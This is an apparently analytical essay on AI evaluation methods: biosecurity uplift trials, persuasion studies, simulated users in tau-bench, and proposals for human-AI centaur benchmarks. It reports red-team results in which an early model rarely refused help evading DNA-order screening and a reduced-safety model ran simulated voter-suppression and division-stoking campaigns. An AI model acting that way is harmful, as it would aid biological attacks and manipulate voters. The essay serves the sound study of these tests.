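The rest of the testing for Mythos 5.1 helps explain why the user's knowledge matters. The model made plans that were too optimistic and told users that practical obstacles were not a problem, but it readily revised the plans when someone objected. Users who knew enough to object caught more of its errors. Anthropic also let some of its science fellows, who were not weapons experts, try to design a dangerous agent. Graders rated their plans only marginally feasible, and the fellows said they had needed their scientific training to get useful answers.

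### The expert teams in the Mythos 5.2 card

By November 2026 Anthropic was testing larger groups of experts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Participants worked on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements.

Of the 16 people who worked on bacteriophages, 13 said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. In the rare-earth scenario, 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days. They had estimated 8.4 days for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5.

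At eight hours a day, 15 working days is 7.5 times as long as the teams had. But neither figure comes from people who worked without the model. The participants imagined how they would have done without it, and the graders guessed how long someone else would need. Similar guesses before METR's first trial were badly wrong. The error here is probably smaller, because a literature review that takes a model minutes does take a person days. The estimates may be right that the model helps but far off on how much.

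Saving time on a report also matters less if the report is not very good. No report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at identifying which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. The highest-rated report came from a team of bacteriophage experts.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but he complains that it is unclear what higher number would have changed the decision. He also doubts that the method would catch a real step change in advance. His first complaint seems right. The April protocol trial had a numerical benchmark that anyone could check, but here a reader can't tell whether 20 working days, or a feasibility score of 5, would have counted as crossing CB-2.

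Over these 18 months, Anthropic's exercises used participants with more expertise because the threshold had changed, and CB-2 tests are meant to show whether a model can replace the world's few leading specialists. The original question about novices remained open, but Anthropic had less and less reason to spend money on answering it.

### OpenAI's recent reports

OpenAI has used a similar precautionary approach. When it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it chose to treat the product as "High capability" in biology and chemistry and applied the matching safeguards (OpenAI, *ChatGPT agent System Card*). Astra and Sol, the two models in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), got the same rating in November 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

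Much of the new biological testing in the GPT-6.2 card concerns what the model can do alone. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picks out several tests he had not seen before:

- Bio-Probe asks the model to predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics.
- EUREKA-Bench asks it to invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology.
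- An exercise by Sequitur Research measures how much of several weeks' laboratory work the model can carry out in a simulation, with no guidance once it has started.

None of these evaluations measures a person's results. The simulated laboratory is still relevant to misuse, because an attacker who can hand the work to an automated facility needs fewer skills. Some model-alone evaluations are therefore useful in their own right, and as models take over more of the work, their solo performance accounts for more of the danger. But most people who want to misuse a model don't have a well-equipped automated laboratory.

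OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get dangerous ideas from a version of Astra without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary without specialist knowledge, and found that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. Even when experts write prompts as a novice might, they recognise which replies are promising, so they may find more than a novice would. They may also ask fewer naive follow-up questions.

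SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped OpenAI test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) lists four approaches, none of them a trial with participants: knowledge benchmarks, tests of the model as an agent, a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests, and manual assessment by virologists. SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later.

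In those four days, SecureBio found that an early version of the model, with its external filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. An uplift trial could not have produced such a result in time for OpenAI to fix the problem before the release on 17 November.

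People who assess models also use "uplift" for their impression of how much a model helps. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says the model gives "meaningful expert uplift" on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, although it still needed a person's judgement. This is useful testimony from people who know the field, but it doesn't measure how much better they did with the model than without it.

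### Novices in a real laboratory

The largest trial of hands-on work came from outside the AI laboratories. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One of the trial's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

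The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from those three companies, without safety filters. The other 76 had the internet only, and the researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use language models. The trial then went as follows:

1. Participants came to the laboratory for 39 sessions of four hours each over eight weeks.
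2. They worked on five tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless type used in gene therapy.
3. They received goals but no instructions. They had to work out the method, find the right materials in a long inventory and learn to use the equipment.
4. They could try each task as often as they liked. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from tested the results.

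The main outcome was success in all three of the central tasks. The table compares the results with what people had expected:

| Success in all three central tasks | With models | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Measured | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with models and five without them succeeded. The difference is far from statistically significant, and with so few successes, the size of any effect is very uncertain. The confidence interval ranges from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

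The other results are more favourable to the models. On growing cells, the easiest of the central tasks, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded against 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in success was larger and significant. But the researchers tested several tasks and two sets of participants, so one significant result is not strong evidence.

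People with models generally got further through the work. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who completes the sixth step of a task has also completed the first five. A small early lead can therefore be counted many times.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to the results of all the tasks and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data. The benefit was most likely modest, though it is quite possible that there was none, and a very large benefit is unlikely for these models and these people.

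Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, probably because a video can show how to handle equipment. Among those with models, heavy users did no better than light users at growing cells. That doesn't prove the models were useless, since people who are struggling may ask for more help.

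### Wrong advice

The obvious explanation for the low success rate was that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people usually learn by working beside someone experienced. A model that only writes text can't easily teach this skill. If this were the whole explanation, better models might not help novices much either.

A November 2026 reanalysis weakens that explanation. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with others at SecureBio and the research institute RAND to read the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. They looked closely at one central task, choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list before joining them. The choice requires only reading and reasoning, so a good model should be able to make it.

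Of the 60 people with models who ordered materials for this task, 29 could have succeeded and 12 did. The notebooks showed that 27 of the others used a wrong combination of pieces in their last attempt, and four used the wrong method. The original coding had counted 56 of the 60 as ordering the right materials, which made it look as though 44 had failed at the bench. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, only some of which were right.

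The success rate at the practical stage therefore rises from 12 in 56 (21%) to 12 in 29 (41%). More than half of the failures among those 60 people involved a mistake that a better answer from the model could have prevented. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models frequently invented wrong sequences and materials for this task.

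The 41% is probably too high as an estimate for everyone. People who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able, and some of the others might have failed at the bench even with the right choice. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. This increase is a rough upper limit on what correct advice about this one choice could have added, and even then most of the 77 people in the group would have failed.

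### What the 2025 result says about newer models

The trial is weak evidence that today's models would give novices little help. It could easily have missed a substantial effect even from the models it tested, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models avoid several of the model errors that held participants back. Newer models also handle badly written prompts much better, which may matter more because novices write such prompts, as many users did in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues.

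Better advice may also have only a limited effect. Of the 29 people who had the right materials and the right method, 17 still failed. Participants also had to succeed at two other central tasks, and few managed all three. Outside the trial, a person would face further problems, such as obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory. Even if a newer model answers more questions correctly, a novice may still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong.

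Hong and colleagues say that their result may not be an appropriate estimate of the worst case. An attacker might have more than eight weeks, more practice with the models and better tools built around them. Most of these differences would make the real risk larger than in the trial, while the steps missing from the trial would make it smaller. Quoting the null result as reassurance about a model released in late 2026 would be a mistake, as was inferring from high benchmark scores in 2025 that novices were about to become capable virologists.

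Repeating the trial with current models would be far more informative than further argument, but it would be expensive. The 153 participants attended an average of 37 sessions each and spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory in total. Because only a handful of people in each group succeeded, a new trial would need easier tasks or more participants. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was supporting longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill, which suggests that it also sees written plans as insufficient.

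### Persuasion

Laboratories and governments also want to know whether models can manipulate people. In tests of this, the person is the target instead of the user, and the outcome is a change in what they believe or do. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups to test for harmful manipulation, among other risks, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025.

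Persuasion trials can be much larger than biology trials because each participant only needs to have a short online conversation. Participants rate their agreement with a statement before and after talking to a model, while a control group has no persuasive conversation. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities tested 19 models this way in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), with nearly 77,000 participants and 707 political issues.

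With so many participants, the researchers could study what makes a model persuasive, and no biology trial has come close to a comparable analysis. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, so a safety test of the ordinary version could underestimate what someone could do with the model after further training. Instructions on how to argue increased persuasiveness by up to 27%, and tailoring the message to the individual had a smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

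Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studied 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India who talked to a model about public policy, finance or health. It measured how often the model used manipulative techniques and, separately, whether people's beliefs and behaviour changed. How often the model used these techniques did not consistently predict these changes. Results also varied between topics and countries, so findings from one setting may not apply to another.

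This directly supports the argument by Ibrahim and colleagues that evaluators have to measure the person as well as the text. A laboratory can also have another model play the target, but that doesn't show whether a real person would give in. The trials are limited too, because paid participants agree to have the conversation and usually have little to lose. Someone deciding about their savings may be more careful, or more frightened and easier to pressure.

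## Simulated users in place of people

Simulated users let developers test how a model asks questions and reacts to the answers without recruiting new people for every model. They are useful only if they behave enough like real users, and two studies tested this directly in early 2026.

### One task in tau-bench

A widely used benchmark of this kind is tau-bench, usually written τ-bench. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, tested AI agents (models that act through software tools) as customer-service staff for an online shop and an airline. They worked at Sierra, a company that builds such agents for businesses. One of the 115 shop tasks goes as follows:

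1. A language model, originally GPT-4, receives a hidden instruction to play a customer called Mei Davis. She wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The instruction adds that she is "in debt and sad today, but very brief".
2. The agent receives the shop's rules and 15 tools, such as one for looking up an order and one for processing a return. It can't see Mei's instruction, and the simulated Mei can't see how it uses the tools.
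3. The two exchange messages until the simulated customer ends the conversation or the agent has taken 30 actions.
4. A program compares the shop's database with the only correct final state and searches the agent's messages for the information Mei wanted.

The shop allows only one return or exchange for each delivered order. Mei would get $54.04 back by returning the bottle and save $41.64 by making the exchange, so she should choose the return. The agent passes if that return is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain both figures.

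This check is fast and objective, but it can miss bad service. If an agent processes the return without asking Mei to confirm, it breaks the shop's rules but still passes. The check also requires an instruction that allows only one outcome, although real customers are often less sure of what they want. To meet this requirement, Yao and colleagues ran the tasks repeatedly and rewrote any ambiguous instructions.

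The great advantage is the price. With GPT-4o as the agent, a conversation cost about $0.61, of which the simulated customer accounted for $0.23.

### The chance of succeeding every time

A shop needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If each attempt has an 80% chance of success and the attempts are independent, pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Coding benchmarks often use pass@k instead, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. In this example, pass@4 would be 99.8%.

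To estimate pass^k for a task, the researchers run it *n* times, count the successes *c* and calculate:

pass^k = (ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes) ÷ (ways to choose *k* of the *n* attempts)

With six successes in eight attempts, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 21%.

An agent with an average success rate of 80% has a pass^4 of about 41% if every task is equally hard for it, but 80% if it always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and never on the rest. GPT-4o fell between these extremes. It solved 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2%.

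Yao and colleagues set the agent to give its most predictable replies, so much of the variation between attempts probably came from the simulated customer's wording. But the same model played that customer from the same instruction every time. Real customers vary more, so pass^k may overestimate how reliably an agent would serve them.

### Successors and release reports

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives tools to the simulated customer as well as the agent. In its telephone-support tasks, the agent may have to persuade the customer to turn off airplane mode because it can't do so itself. Agents succeeded about 20 percentage points less often when they had to guide a customer than when they controlled all the tools. The medical trial found a similar drop when models worked with users instead of alone, although in *τ²-Bench* a model plays the user.

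The tools also kept the simulated customer under better control, with an error rate of 16% in the telephone tasks, compared with 40% in the older shop tasks. But Barres and colleagues wanted the customer to be predictable, which doesn't necessarily make it realistic.

In March 2026, Sierra's *τ³-Bench* added banking tasks that draw on 698 internal documents, and phone calls with accents, background noise and interruptions. The best model solved about 25% of the banking tasks, and only 40% when it was given exactly the documents it needed. Voice agents solved 26% to 38% of tasks under realistic call conditions, while text agents that reason before replying solved about 85%.

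Once models score 85%, faulty tasks start to matter because they may cause some of the remaining failures. Sierra corrected many of the older faulty tasks using outside audits, including one by Amazon. But *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that some tasks still have no solution or no single correct outcome, and that the way τ-bench combines scores makes some models look better than they are.

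Sierra calls τ-bench the de facto standard for researchers and model builders. Sierra has an interest in praising its own benchmark, but Anthropic contributed several of the corrections, which suggests that its staff had examined individual tasks closely. Even so, Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists no version of τ-bench among its capability tests, and its section on professional work has six other benchmarks. It is unclear whether other laboratories' latest release reports include τ-bench. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, runs the bank tasks and publishes the cost and time per task.

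### Real customers on the same tasks

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) each replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with people and kept everything else the same. Participants read the hidden instruction and played the customer in their own words.

| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
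| --- | --- | --- |
| People | About 340, in four countries | 451, mostly in the US |
| Tasks | 18 (shop) | 165 (shop and airline) |
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Success with people | 45.2% (US participants) | 63.6% |
| Success with simulated users | 50% | Up to 77.8% |

The agent's 50% success rate with the simulated customer results from how Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks. They first ran the agent five times on every task with the simulated customer, then chose three tasks at each of six levels, from no successes to five. The overall gap is about five points because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with US participants on tasks it had never solved with the simulated customer, but in only 39.0% on tasks it had solved three times out of five.

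Chance probably explains part of the first result, because an agent that succeeds 20% of the time fails five times in a row about once in three. Chance is a weaker explanation for the second result. However, there were three tasks at each level, so one unusual task could make a large difference.

The choice of simulated user also affects an agent's score. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Laboratories that use different simulated users therefore can't safely compare their scores.

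Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulated users with people. Most of the general-purpose models made the agent look better than it did with people, by as much as 14 points. The table shows how GPT-4o's messages differed from those of real participants:

| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o as the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
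| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give every detail at once. In one illustration, the simulated customer opens with her full name, email address, order number and order date, while the real one asks for help with a return and gives only the name "Sarah", so the agent has to find out the rest. When something went wrong, real customers complained that it was ridiculous, while simulated ones politely suggested something else. Software counted most of these habits by matching words, so the percentages are approximate.

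To summarise the differences, Zhou and colleagues built an index from 0 to 100. For each habit, they double the smaller of the two figures and divide it by the sum of both. GPT-4o's politeness therefore scores 2 × 15.3 ÷ (15.3 + 49.0), or 48 out of 100. The index averages six scores. Four cover groups of habits, one covers how closely the agent's success rates with simulated users match its success rates with people, and one covers how closely the simulated user's ratings of the agent match people's. The best simulated user scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

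A simulated user can sound unlike a person and still predict an agent's success rate with people fairly well. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for communication style, but the agent's success rates with GPT-4o and with people differed by an average of 9.6 points across levels of difficulty, compared with 8.1 points between two groups of people. A developer who wants to estimate a success rate should therefore check how closely success rates with the simulated user match those with people, rather than choose the simulated user that sounds most human.

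Neither study shows whether simulated users rank agents correctly, because each tested people with only one agent. A benchmark that overestimates every agent by 14 points can still rank them correctly. But if some agents are much better than others at dealing with vague or angry customers, the order could be different with real people.

### Whose success the program counts

Zhou and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent had done what they wanted. They said yes in 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check and in about 67% of those that passed. The check's result was therefore almost unrelated to whether participants thought the task was done.

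The check may still be right, because a participant can't see the database and may leave happy after the agent has returned the wrong item, much as HALIE's crossword players were happy with wrong answers. Faulty tasks could also explain some of the disagreement. But a shop would want to know both whether the return was correct and whether the customer was satisfied, and a single pass mark can't measure both.

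A simulated user's ratings are no substitute for people's. As the simulated user, GPT-5.1 rated the agent much higher than participants did on human-likeness and higher on willingness to use it again, but slightly lower on task completion.

Simulated users can also hide differences between groups of people. Seshadri and colleagues' agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white US participants who speak Standard American English, but only 39.4% with Black participants who speak African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after they adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people over 55, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second rate comes from only 22 people. A benchmark with one standard simulated customer would produce a single score and miss this gap.

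### Can a simulation be evidence about people?

Some social scientists want to replace experimental participants with language models, which raises the same problem. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman et al., 2026) argues against accepting such simulations too easily. It describes researchers who treat a simulation as valid because readers can't tell its answers from a person's, its results agree with economic theory, or a graph of its answers looks about right.

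Checking that simulated users' messages pass as human, or that their behavior agrees with theory, is a weak test of whether they can replace people. Suppose 30% of real customers give up when an agent asks a third question, but simulated customers never do. Every simulated message could pass as human, and the agent's measured success rate would still be too high. Agreement with theory is also weak evidence if the experiment is meant to find where people depart from the theory.

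Anthis and colleagues defend the approach in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025). They define these simulations as producing accurate and verifiable data that researchers can use "as if it were behavioral data collected from human research subjects". Their argument is about simulations that researchers could develop. A simulated user that nobody has checked against people doesn't yet meet their definition, so the two papers may disagree less than their titles suggest.

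How much checking a simulation needs depends on its purpose. If an agent refunds the wrong item to a simulated customer, the developer has found a real bug, even if the customer sounded unnatural. But a claim that the agent will satisfy 78% of customers needs evidence from real customers. Zhou and colleagues sensibly suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

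### Attempts to make simulated users more realistic

Zhou and colleagues tried to fix the problem by telling GPT-5-mini to act more like a person, using a prompt based on their findings. On 50 tasks, some of the model's habits moved closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average error in predicted success rates rose from 18 to 29 points. This was a small test of one prompt, so it shows only that the problem isn't easy to fix this way.

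Training simulated users has had mixed results. Chang and colleagues' simulated user predicted real users' results better after training on ChatBench conversations. But in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human behaviour did no better than ordinary models. One sometimes began by introducing itself as a customer service agent. The agent being tested succeeded less often with these four models than with people, probably because the models were bad at following instructions and not because they were realistically difficult.

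One plausible reason the results differ is that ChatBench's simulated user was trained on data from people doing the same kind of task. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) similarly bases its simulated online shoppers on a study of real ones. If this explains the difference, developers will need new human data for each kind of product, and probably again as people change how they use AI. They would still have to recruit people, though fewer than they would without simulation.

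### Agents that try out applications

A model can also stand in for a person who tries a product and judges it. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent use websites and games by clicking and typing before another model judged them. Much of the team works at Arena, which supplied 6,858 pairs of applications on which real users had voted. The researchers left out ties, and also votes from people who had spent less than a minute with the applications.

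With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the results were as follows:

| What the judge received | Agreement with users' votes |
| --- | --- |
| Code only | 65.6% |
| Code and a screenshot | 67.6% |
| Code, a screenshot and a record of the agent's 30 actions | 69.1% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the improvement is real but modest, and more than half of it came from the screenshot. With GPT 5.6 Luna as the judge, none of the additions made a significant difference. Perfect agreement is probably impossible because two people often prefer different websites.

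The method did better at finding faults. A judge deciding whether particular features of a game worked was right 77.0% of the time when it could read only the code, and 81.6% of the time when it also had a record of the agent's play. When agents used this kind of feedback to repair broken features, they fixed 75.5% within five attempts, compared with 55.4% when they relied on the code alone. Simulated users are well suited to finding problems such as a character falling through the floor, which are faults no matter who is playing.

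### Anthropic's influence test

The safety tests in Anthropic's September 2026 card use simulated users. Policy experts write a persona, a goal and a set of tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays a user who gradually steers the conversation towards something harmful. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. Simulating the user is easier to justify here than in τ-bench, because the test measures the model's replies, not what the user does with them. Real people may still try approaches that the simulated conversations don't include.

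The card's test of influence campaigns depends much more on the people the model is trying to influence. The model runs a several-week campaign on simulated social media, creating accounts, posting messages and dealing with bans. In one scenario it tries to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it tries to inflame divisions between groups. Anthropic used a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training, and the fully trained model refused both tasks.

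| Model (reduced safety training) | Discouraging voters (median, out of 32) | Inflaming divisions (median, out of 32) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

These scores put Mythos 5.1 in the range for Tier 2, Anthropic's higher threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can build relationships, exploit trust and change beliefs over the long term without the target noticing.

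Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and Claude, rather than real people, played the targets. Only a real person can come to trust a model or keep a changed belief after the conversation ends.

If the simulated targets are as cooperative as τ-bench's simulated customers, the scores exaggerate the danger, but without a comparison with people, they could equally understate it. Anthropic can't ethically check this by running a real campaign to stop people voting. Studies with consenting participants, such as the persuasion trials, can measure whether a conversation changes people's beliefs, but the participants know they are in a study. Anthropic says it is developing a more realistic test and strengthening its protections in the meantime.

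## Proposals for centaur evaluations

Two position papers at the machine learning conference ICML proposed making tests with real people a routine part of AI evaluation. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) call such a test a centaur evaluation, after the "centaurs" of computer chess, which are teams of a person and a program. Kulveit and colleagues made a similar case a year later and set out in more detail what to measure.

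### What a centaur evaluation specifies

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, defines the term on a project page with the same title as the 2025 paper. In a centaur evaluation, a person and an AI system jointly solve a task through an explicit interface and under an explicit scoring rule. The designer has to specify:

- who takes part, and what training they may have
- what the person and the model can each see and do
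- how results count, including any limits on time and tokens.

Researchers can add people to an existing benchmark, as ChatBench did with MMLU questions, or design tasks for human-AI pairs from the start, as CentaurEval did. The definition of a centaur evaluation also allows simulated people.

To compare models, the lab borrows the production function from economics, which gives a firm's output for each combination of capital and labour:

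Y = fᵢ(K, L)

Y is the score that a person and model *i* achieve together, K is the model's budget in tokens or computing power, and L is the person's time in minutes. Setting L to zero gives the score of the model alone, and setting K to zero gives the score of the person alone.

In this invented example, two models have the same token budget:

| Person's time | Score without AI | With Model A | With Model B |
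| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 70 | 60 |
| 30 minutes | 40 | 74 | 76 |
| 60 minutes | 50 | 75 | 84 |

Model A is better for someone who wants to hand over the task completely, and Model B is better for someone with an hour to spend on it. The second half-hour adds one point with Model A and eight with Model B. The lab calls this gain the marginal value of human time, which a model-alone evaluation can't measure.

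According to Kulveit and colleagues, Haupt and Brynjolfsson propose randomised trials to measure these effects. Researchers might randomly give some participants 30 minutes and others 60, or vary the token budget. If participants chose their own time, those who were struggling would probably work longest, so extra time would seem to lower the score.

They also propose lasting leaderboards on which pairs of people and models compete. The lab hopes entrants will share transcripts so that others can copy what worked. But if entrants bring their own people, a winning score may owe more to an unusually skilled person than to the model. Organisers could solve this by randomly assigning people to models, but would then learn less about what the best users can do.

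In November 2026, 16 months after the paper appeared at ICML, the lab still described its own centaur evaluations as "currently being prepared". *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark of labour-market tasks for AI agents, cites the paper in arguing that evaluators need to design both the tasks and how people and agents work together.

### The economic argument

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) had already set out the economic case for including people. It traces the goal of copying human abilities, which many researchers have pursued, to Alan Turing's 1950 "imitation game", in which a machine succeeds if nobody can tell its answers from a person's. A machine that does what workers already do substitutes for them, so employers need them less and they lose bargaining power. If a machine instead complements workers by helping them do something new, they remain necessary and can insist on a share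 of the gains.

Brynjolfsson thinks technologists, businesses and governments all have too much incentive to automate. A researcher who copies a human skill knows the goal is achievable. A manager can swap a machine into one task and easily measure the savings. US law also taxes labour more heavily than capital. But when people lose their jobs, their communities bear much of the cost rather than the company.

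He also argues that automation is the less ambitious goal. If ancient Greek engineers had automated every job of their time, people would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots, but no modern medicine. About 60% of workers now are in occupations that didn't exist in 1940.

On the lab's page, Haupt connects this argument to benchmarks. He says that if researchers measure how well models do human tasks, they will improve models at those tasks and not at working with people.

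Economists have disputed the claim that automation harms workers. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that automating one task can help people with other tasks, and that the effect on inequality depends mostly on whose tasks are automated. Satellite navigation, for example, automated a skill that some taxi drivers had spent years learning, but let people without that skill drive for a living. A benchmark that encourages automation could therefore be good for many workers.

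### Measures and tiers

Kulveit and colleagues share the economic worry but have a further aim. They want models to become better at asking questions, admitting uncertainty, adapting to what a person wants and helping people learn. They propose three groups of measures:

| Group | What evaluators would measure |
| --- | --- |
| Team task performance | Quality, time and resources, stability across conditions, novelty |
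| Human-centric outcomes | Satisfaction, learning, mental effort, appropriate reliance on the AI, sense of control |
| Collaborative fluency | Effort spent communicating, shared understanding, response to the partner's needs, recovery from mistakes |

The weight given to each measure would depend on the work. When an AI system recommends and a person decides, evaluators would give the most weight to whether the person overrules the system at the right times. When a person supervises an AI system, evaluators would look at how many errors the person catches and whether their attention lasts.

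Testing every version of a model this way would be far too slow, so Kulveit and colleagues suggest three tiers:

1. Test the model alone, to screen for basic abilities quickly and cheaply.
2. Use surrogates, such as simulated users, to try out designs for collaboration.
3. Test with real participants when a system is close to deployment, or when a new field needs a baseline.

The second tier is the weakest. Kulveit and colleagues accept that surrogates probably miss people's biases, tiredness and emotions, and they expect wider use to encourage researchers to check the surrogates. Those checks may take a while, as they did for τ-bench, which appeared in 2024 but whose tasks were tried on real people only in 2026, in two studies.

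They also ask developers who release a model to report how well people work with it, alongside its solo scores.

### A first benchmark with four conditions

Kulveit and colleagues would begin with software, using real issues (bug reports and requests) from open-source projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Participants would work under one of four conditions. The results below are invented:

| Condition | Issues resolved, out of 100 | Person's time per issue |
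| --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | 50 | 60 minutes |
| AI alone | 65 | None |
| Person and AI together in real time (synchronous) | 75 | 40 minutes |
| Person and AI in turns (asynchronous) | 70 | 10 minutes |

Four conditions allow six comparisons:

| Comparison | Difference | What it would reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone and person alone | +15 | Which is stronger, as in an ordinary benchmark with a human baseline |
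| Real time and person alone | +25 | Uplift from working with the AI throughout |
| Turns and person alone | +20 | Uplift from handing over the work and reviewing it |
| Real time and AI alone | +10 | What the person adds by steering the work |
| Turns and AI alone | +5 | What the person adds by reviewing it |
| Real time and turns | +5 | What closer collaboration adds |

In this example the AI is stronger than the person, so the two comparisons with the AI alone also measure synergy. Synergy is positive in both, but that doesn't show whether the gain is worth the person's time. Reviewing the AI's work takes 1,000 minutes across 100 issues and resolves five more than the AI does alone, or 200 minutes per extra issue. Working with the AI in real time takes another 3,000 minutes and resolves another five, or 600 minutes per extra issue. A company might reasonably choose to have the person only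 review the AI's work.

Most of the earlier trials lacked at least one of these conditions. For example, METR's first trial had no comparable score for the AI alone, and CentaurEval had both baselines but tested only one way for people and AI to work together. The proposal also measures whether reviewers accept the code, which matters because maintainers reject many solutions that pass automatic tests.

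The condition without AI would be the hardest to recruit for, since many developers now refuse to work without it. The meaning of "AI alone" is also not entirely clear. As *Cyborg evals* points out, somebody has to write the instructions and build the software around the model, so two laboratories could get quite different scores from the same model. If the issues are old, the model may also have seen the solutions in training.

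### Do benchmarks steer development?

Both position papers depend on the claim that benchmarks direct research. There is good evidence that benchmarks influence which methods researchers use. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), chess led AI researchers in the 1960s to focus on searching through possible moves and to neglect other problems and approaches. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports a similar argument about the years after 2014, when several older methods declined rapidly. Deep learning suited the benchmarks of the time because researchers could reliably raise its scores by scaling it up.

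Companies also reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score well on tests such as ARC-AGI, according to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025).

Chatbot Arena may be the most relevant case because its scores come from people's votes. The Llama 4 episode showed that laboratories will work to raise such a score, but Meta tried to win votes, which is different from helping people get something done.

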